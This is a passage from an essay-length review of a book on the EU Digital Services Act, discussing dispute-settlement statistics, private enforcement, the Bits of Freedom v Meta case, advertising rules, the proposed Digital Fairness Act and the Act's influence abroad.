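Husovec's main worry is that the Act depends on organisations and habits that a law can encourage but not create. Trusted flaggers have to be local, because a Dutch group against hate speech can't do much about posts in Romanian, and they need a steady income. He also wants consumer associations to help users with complaints, as Article 86 allows, and researchers to receive independent grants. Above all, users have to know their rights and use them.

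Appelman (2024) reported from the WODC study that almost a third of Dutch people did not know they could report harmful content to a platform. A Dutch survey, *Schadelijke content en toegang tot recht op onlineplatforms* (2023), found that one in five people encounter harmful behaviour online but only half of them do anything about it, even though many consider the problem serious. The Dutch consumer and market authority has since found that awareness of the Act is very low, according to Mondaq's *Awareness campaign on Digital Services Act launched*.

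### Complaints and disputes in numbers

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, the easiest remedy, in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

These are cases in which a platform changed its own decision. They do not include court cases, and the European Commission gives separate figures for dispute bodies. Many people got a post or an account back, but the figures don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because most users never appeal and nobody outside the company checked the 115 million or so appeals that failed. According to the same release, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. Users therefore mostly argue about company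 rules, which a company can rewrite if it dislikes the outcome, as Kuczerawy pointed out.

The dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an analysis by Eder, Russo and colleagues on the Observatory's website, compares the reports of five of the nine certified dispute bodies. The writers work for either User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they also report its failures.

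User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. Many of these users won by default, so the figure is weaker evidence of bad moderation, or of the bias that Kuczerawy feared, than it seems. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights had to decide 66% of cases without enough information, and it decided nearly all of those for the user. Where it could examine the law and the facts, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 7,000 default decisions and reviewed the content in only about 3,000 cases, of which users won 59%. Even these lower rates cover only people who felt strongly enough to complain, so they don't measure how accurate moderation is overall.

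Eder and colleagues also report that, after the rulings, the final outcome matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. When they counted only cases in which complainants got what they wanted, the rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

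Meta's record at this body does not fit Ortolani's expectation that very large platforms could not systematically ignore the rulings. The fees don't seem to have had the effect Husovec hoped for either, and a few thousand cases a year are unlikely to cost a company of Meta's size enough to make it change its systems. The difference between Meta and TikTok suggests that much depends on how willing a company is to cooperate. In 2026 Meta promised the Commission that it would make its decisions easier to challenge, but these figures predate that promise.

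Platforms may have better reasons not to cooperate. YouTube supplied no content in most of the 343 eligible disputes users brought against it at Appeals Centre Europe up to August 2025. YouTube said the body lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Technical problems also slow the process, and users are unsure which cases the system covers. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21.

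### Suing under the Act

Husovec argued that courts have to make up for the limits of regulators because "there will always be too few officials chasing too many problems". But he pointed out that if a platform closes an account in breach of the rules, the Act describes the care the platform owed without clearly giving the user a claim in court. National contract and tort law might provide one, and he urged parliaments to create new claims where it didn't.

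Van Hoboken and his colleagues have since examined that gap. In *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, a report for the Observatory, Leerssen, van Duin and colleagues asked which duties a private claimant could enforce. Leerssen, van Duin and van Hoboken developed the argument in *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), an article for private lawyers that concentrates on Articles 14, 25 and 35.

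They point out that the Act clearly provides for some private claims. Article 54 gives users a right to compensation, Article 86 lets an organisation act for them, and Article 90 adds the Act to the EU's rules on collective actions. A person can sue directly over a particular duty if the provision has "direct effect", which in EU law means it is clear, precise and unconditional enough for a national court to apply without further legislation. Otherwise, the claimant needs a basis in national law, such as contract or tort. The court can then use the Act to help decide what the platform owed, which lawyers call indirect effect.

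Leerssen and colleagues consider Article 14 one of the clearest grounds for a direct claim. It requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for fundamental rights. Contract law usually treats a platform and its users as equals who have freely agreed to those terms. Quintais, Appelman and Fahy (2022), three of the book's editors, argue in *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* that this equality does not exist in practice. Article 14 gives the user, as the weaker party, a rule to rely on, because it covers how the platform treats that user in a particular decision. On this reading, a person whose account a platform wrongly closed has a stronger case than Husovec thought.

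Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. It is also a strong candidate for direct effect, but claimants have to show that they are entitled to sue over a design that affects everyone. They also risk losing because they relied on the wrong law, even if the design is manipulative, since Article 25 does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

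Article 35 is much harder to use. It lets very large platforms choose which measures to take against systemic risks, so an individual can hardly claim a right to any one of them. Leerssen and colleagues see two ways around this. A court could take the duty into account in an ordinary contract or tort case, for example when deciding whether a company was careless about a danger it had already identified. Or users could wait for a regulator to find a breach and then sue for damages. They would still have to prove their own loss, which is difficult when the harm is to an election or public debate.

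The report also covers Article 40(12), on researchers' access to public data, and describes it as a strong basis for claims. The conditions researchers must meet before they can sue are less certain.

A claimant's chances also depend on where they live. National law governs procedure, and the Act has no rules on which country's courts may hear a case. As Ortolani explains, claimants must rely on the EU's general rules, under which someone who does not count as a consumer may be unable to sue in their own country. The choice between contract and tort matters here too, because a user has a contract with the platform but the victim of someone else's post may not. Claimants must also decide whether to seek money or an order, and whether to act alone or through an organisation. Leerssen and colleagues advise them to weigh how important an issue is against their chances of winning.

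### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram choose posts. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and Article 27(3) requires the choice of feed to be directly and easily accessible. Meta offered such a feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched back to the profiled version when users opened another section or restarted the app.

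The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the court linked users' control over their feeds to their freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections. The court saw no reason to think that a user who moves to another section wants to return to profiling. It held that making people choose repeatedly, which tires them out, also violated Article 25. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice and make it easier to find within two weeks, or pay €100,000 a day up to €5 million.

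Meta said it needed six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the Dutch parliamentary elections, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Bits of Freedom had used urgent proceedings because of those elections, but Meta did not make the changes until 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court rejected the group's complaint that Instagram users would not understand the small arrow that opens the menu of feeds. It awarded the group €4,697 in costs, not the full legal expenses it had requested from Meta, so even a successful claimant may need other funding.

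The case supports Leerssen and colleagues' view that courts can enforce design duties at the request of private parties. Dutch law on collective claims also solved the problem of who may sue. But the case is a weaker precedent than the result suggests, because Meta withdrew its main objections before the appeal hearing and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not have to decide what Articles 25, 27 and 38 mean. Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act and would contest the ruling in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law but not reconsider the facts.

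Meta argued that the Commission and other European regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound and notes that the Commission had not yet issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3). The order protects only users in the Netherlands. Brandstätter (2026) warns in *Big Tech is seeing lawsuits stack up over EU digital rules* that more such cases could leave platforms with different obligations across member states, although the EU adopted the Act partly to give them a single set of rules.

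## What the Act leaves out, its influence abroad and the book's reception

The book's main dispute is about advertising. Large social media companies earn most of their money from advertisements targeted using data about each person's behaviour. Becker Castellaro and Penfrat, writing for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argue that the Act leaves this business largely intact and so misses the main cause of the harm. Geese blames the same business for the rise of authoritarian politics, but she believes the Act gives regulators and researchers a way to address it.

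### The dispute over the business model

Becker Castellaro and Penfrat argue that platforms decide what to recommend and remove partly by what earns the most, and that larger profits strengthen this motive. In 2021, Alphabet, which owns YouTube, had a net income of $76 billion and Meta had $39 billion. The two writers think better moderation cannot protect people from harmful posts as long as those posts help to earn such sums.

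The advertising also depends on personal data, much of which companies infer from what people read, buy and install. In theory the GDPR allows this only with consent, but many companies obtain it through deceptive design, such as a pop-up that offers no real way to refuse. Becker Castellaro and Penfrat cite a 2022 study that found deceptive designs on 97% of the 75 most popular websites and apps. They conclude that the Act's ban on deceptive interfaces does not apply to these pop-ups, because Article 25 excludes practices that the GDPR covers.

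The Act directly limits targeted advertising in only two ways. Article 26(3) bars platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about their health, religion or political opinions. Article 28(2) bars them from showing any advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Platforms can still target adults using all their other data.

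Becker Castellaro and Penfrat describe two ways around the ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements. The ban covers only advertisements that platforms show to their own users, so it leaves out those that Google places on other companies' websites. Platforms can also use a substitute for a sensitive category, such as an interest in baby toys for pregnancy. The ban would still apply if the substitute "revealed" the sensitive fact, so its reach depends largely on how courts interpret that word.

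Geese describes these limits, which she does not defend, as the result of a struggle between people who wanted to keep the existing system and people who wanted advertising to use no personal data at all. She writes that the public has so far learned how platforms work mainly from whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. She is optimistic because she expects the Act's risk assessments and data access to change this and give legislators findings they can use to write more precise rules.

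The two essays are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Becker Castellaro and Penfrat also call the Act a step forward, because the debate about it taught politicians how the advertising business works. The disagreement is about whether more information will change such a profitable business.

The evidence so far mostly supports Becker Castellaro and Penfrat. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief for the Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) reviewed three rounds of risk assessments and found that platforms had largely avoided assessing the risks of recommender systems and interfaces built to hold people's attention. The companies wrote instead about "bad actors" who post illegal material, which is the narrow view of risk that Geese hoped the Act would end. Albert, Sax and Helberger were arguing for a new law, so they had a reason to stress the Act's failures. Geese's hope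 also depends on how the Commission responds to poor assessments, and its preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements shows that it is willing to reject one.

### How advertisements find people

Ranganathan examines how a platform decides who sees an advertisement. Her first example is a Facebook advertisement that the Commission itself paid for. It invited people to comment on EU digital principles and went out to over a million people.

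Advertisers once had to describe the audience they wanted, for instance by age or interests, but now they can ask for a result, such as 100 installations of an app, and the platform's system finds the people most likely to produce it. The system may pick out people who are easy to exploit, or leave out a whole group, without any advertiser asking for it. Ranganathan argues that disclosure rules still follow those for political advertising in newspapers and on television, where the main concern was who had paid.

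Ranganathan accepts that the Act improves on what companies did voluntarily. Meta's disclosures covered only "political" advertisements, which brought in less than 1% of its advertising revenue, while the Act covers all advertisements. Very large platforms must also supply the data in a form researchers can analyse in bulk. But Article 26 requires only "meaningful information" about why a person sees an advertisement, and she expects platforms to offer broad categories such as age and gender. She cites a report that Facebook uses more than two million data points to match an advertisement to a user.

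Early enforcement fits her criticism. The advertising parts of the X fine and TikTok's commitments covered only ad archives, not how the companies choose who sees ads.

### Influencers' paid posts

Goanta writes about influencers, whose paid posts can look like their unpaid ones. Under Article 3(r), something counts as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to present it, so most of the Act's advertising rules do not apply when a brand pays an influencer directly. They may apply if the deal goes through a scheme like TikTok's Branded Missions, in which the platform offers brands' tasks to creators.

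Article 31 requires online marketplaces to design their services so that traders can give consumers the legally required information. Goanta doubts whether regulators will treat a service like Instagram, which is both a social network and a place to shop, as a marketplace.

Goanta argues that an undisclosed paid post is illegal content, because it breaks EU consumer law. But legislators wrote consumer law for traders, in this case the influencers, and authorities with few staff may check only the most famous ones. She and her co-authors have proposed a "legal compliance API", an automated connection through which authorities could check a platform's data for breaches. She admits that such monitoring needs safeguards, but sees no alternative given the number of posts.

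### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would fill much of the gap that Goanta found. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have to label every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and brands would have to ensure that they did. It would no longer matter whether the platform was paid. Authorities would still have to find unlabelled posts, because these duties fall on influencers and brands. Goanta also mentions that a Belgian ministry had told influencers to publish their address. Under the proposal, those who do not sell directly to consumers would no longer have to.

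The proposal does less about targeted advertising. Article 12 would extend the Act's two bans to traders other than online platforms, which answers part of Becker Castellaro and Penfrat's complaint. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not contain one. A ban on using certain data also does not meet Ranganathan's objection that nobody outside the company knows how its system chooses an audience from the data it may use.

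The proposal would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader with a website or app, and it lists ten practices that are always unfair. It is more lenient towards features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that companies would mostly only have to let users turn these features off. She is a policy adviser at EDRi, so the organisation's position has changed little since the book. The Commission considered having the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models. Yet in its own consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that companies could blame the law for them.

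In their brief, Albert and colleagues had asked for much more. They wanted a ban on design that systematically puts a company's interests above its users' autonomy, and a requirement that companies prove their designs are fair. They did not discuss influencers or ad delivery. The proposal does adopt one idea that helps their case. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could protect someone who keeps scrolling and buys nothing.

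None of this is law yet. When the Commission published the text, Parliament and the Council still had to take positions on it. Duball still described it as a proposal on 23 November in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

### Influence outside the EU

Lawyers call the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. Ilori explains that it can happen when a company applies its European system everywhere instead of building a separate one, or when another government puts similar rules into its own law. Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa have data protection laws that resemble the GDPR.

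In the foreword, van Hoboken and colleagues ask why the EU is trying to set international standards at all, and whether it has thought about the side effects. They see only a thin line between protecting rights online and competing with other regions over regulation. Geese, who is much less hesitant, reports interest in the Act from the United States, Brazil, Pakistan and Japan, and thinks Europe can save the internet from domination by "surveillance companies".

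Ilori's essay describes what the side effects might be in Africa. Many African countries have vague criminal laws against insults, false information or sedition, and police have used them to arrest people for what they wrote online. If such a country copied Article 16 of the Act, anyone could report a post as illegal under those laws, and platforms would have a reason to remove it. The false-news laws of Malta and Cyprus raise the same problem, but those laws must comply with EU law. A country that copied only the Act would not have that limit.

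Ilori also worries about Article 40, which lets regulators demand data from platforms without first going to a court. Governments in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Eritrea have been involved in online disinformation, so he considers it dangerous to give them this power. Enforcement would also be expensive, although African regulators could charge platforms a fee as the Commission does.

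He would prefer African governments to start from a declaration on free expression that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2019. The declaration calls on states to review criminal laws on sedition, insult and false news. It also says that an independent judicial authority must order any removal of content, except in emergencies, when a court reviews the request afterwards. This process is slower than the Act's notice system but harder for a government to abuse.

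Keller, an American specialist in platform law, thinks the Act is better than most proposals elsewhere but advises other countries to wait a few years before copying it. She expects people everywhere to benefit from clearer terms of service, better explanations of algorithms and more research. She also expects harm, partly because companies may quietly agree to restrict speech to please European regulators.

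Keller's other concern is competition. Facebook published its first transparency report in 2013, when it was worth $139 billion. It did not let users appeal against the removal of photos, videos and posts until 2018, when it was worth $374 billion and had about 35,000 employees. Under the Act, a new platform takes on similar duties once it reaches €10 million and fifty employees. The scale is new even for large companies. YouTube already allowed appeals for the roughly nine million videos it removed every three months, but the Act extends this right to about a billion removed comments. Keller suspects that smaller companies may stop allowing comments.

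She recommends that other countries copy the Act's attention to procedure and its choice not to make platforms remove lawful but harmful speech. She warns against fixed deadlines for removal and against small national differences that force companies to build a new system for each country. She also wanted others to wait for the Act's results, which are now coming in. Legislators considering out-of-court dispute bodies can see, for instance, that Meta rarely gave complainants what they wanted after rulings by one such body, User Rights.

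Britain legislated without waiting, but its Online Safety Act of 2023 partly fits Keller's advice. The Act requires services to assess risks. Before it passed, the government dropped a plan to regulate content that is legal but harmful to adults, though it kept duties to protect children from some lawful content. Keller also thought that a US Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws restricting platforms' freedom to remove posts might bring enormous changes. In 2024 the Court sent the dispute back to lower courts, and a majority indicated that the US Constitution protects a platform's choices about which posts to show.

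### Opposition from the United States

Keller had encouraged US lawmakers to imitate much of the Act, but the US government has come to treat it as an attack on American companies and speech. In December 2025, a few weeks after the X fine, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on former commissioner Thierry Breton and several civil society leaders who work against online hate and disinformation. Kaye (2026), in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reports that in July 2026 US lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the Act and its sister law on digital competition under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which can lead to tariffs.

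Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejects the accusation entirely, writing that there is no censorship or discrimination against viewpoints. The X fine supports his view, but Breton's letters to platforms, which European civil society groups had also criticised, are harder to dismiss. The US response may also weaken the Brussels effect, because a smaller country that copies the Act now has to consider how Washington will react.

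### The book's reception

Van Hoboken and colleagues' *Putting the Digital Services Act Into Practice* is free to download. By July 2026, its page on SSRN, a site for academic papers, showed 1,728 downloads and 3,252 abstract views. These figures measure interest in the whole volume, so they do not show which essays people read or cited, and they leave out people who read the essays on Verfassungsblog or in print. Later rules on a subject an essay covered, such as the influencer rules in the Digital Fairness Act, are not evidence that the essay influenced them.

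The political scientist Gerda Falkner provides a more useful test of the book's arguments in *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (2026), which examines whether the Act fits the common view that the EU puts citizens' rights first in digital policy. She took this view from Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect. Falkner collected 280 articles from two specialist news services covering 2019 to 2022, and found 664 statements in which politicians, companies or campaigners said what they wanted from the law. She then compared the options in the four most disputed areas (tracking and profiling, platforms' exemption from publishers' liability, illegal content, and harmful content) with the final text.

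She concluded that legislators consistently chose the options platforms preferred instead of those that did more for citizens' rights. The Commission's draft had already excluded some of the stronger options, so comparing the draft with the final Act would not have shown this.

Falkner's result on tracking supports Becker Castellaro and Penfrat. Her results on liability and harmful content are harder to interpret, because stricter rules for platforms are not always better for citizens. Buri and van Hoboken, for instance, defended large platforms' liability exemption to protect fundamental rights, and Keller's support for leaving lawful speech alone is not based on favouring platforms. Falkner acknowledges that the interests of companies and citizens can overlap, but considers the division justified because the two camps in the debate were so clearly opposed. Her method also measures what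 legislators chose rather than how well the Act works.

Falkner thinks it is urgent to admit how timid the Act is, because this would help to resist attempts inside and outside the EU to weaken it further. Leerssen had noticed that his colleagues were reluctant to criticise the Act, which is the opposite reaction to the same pressure.
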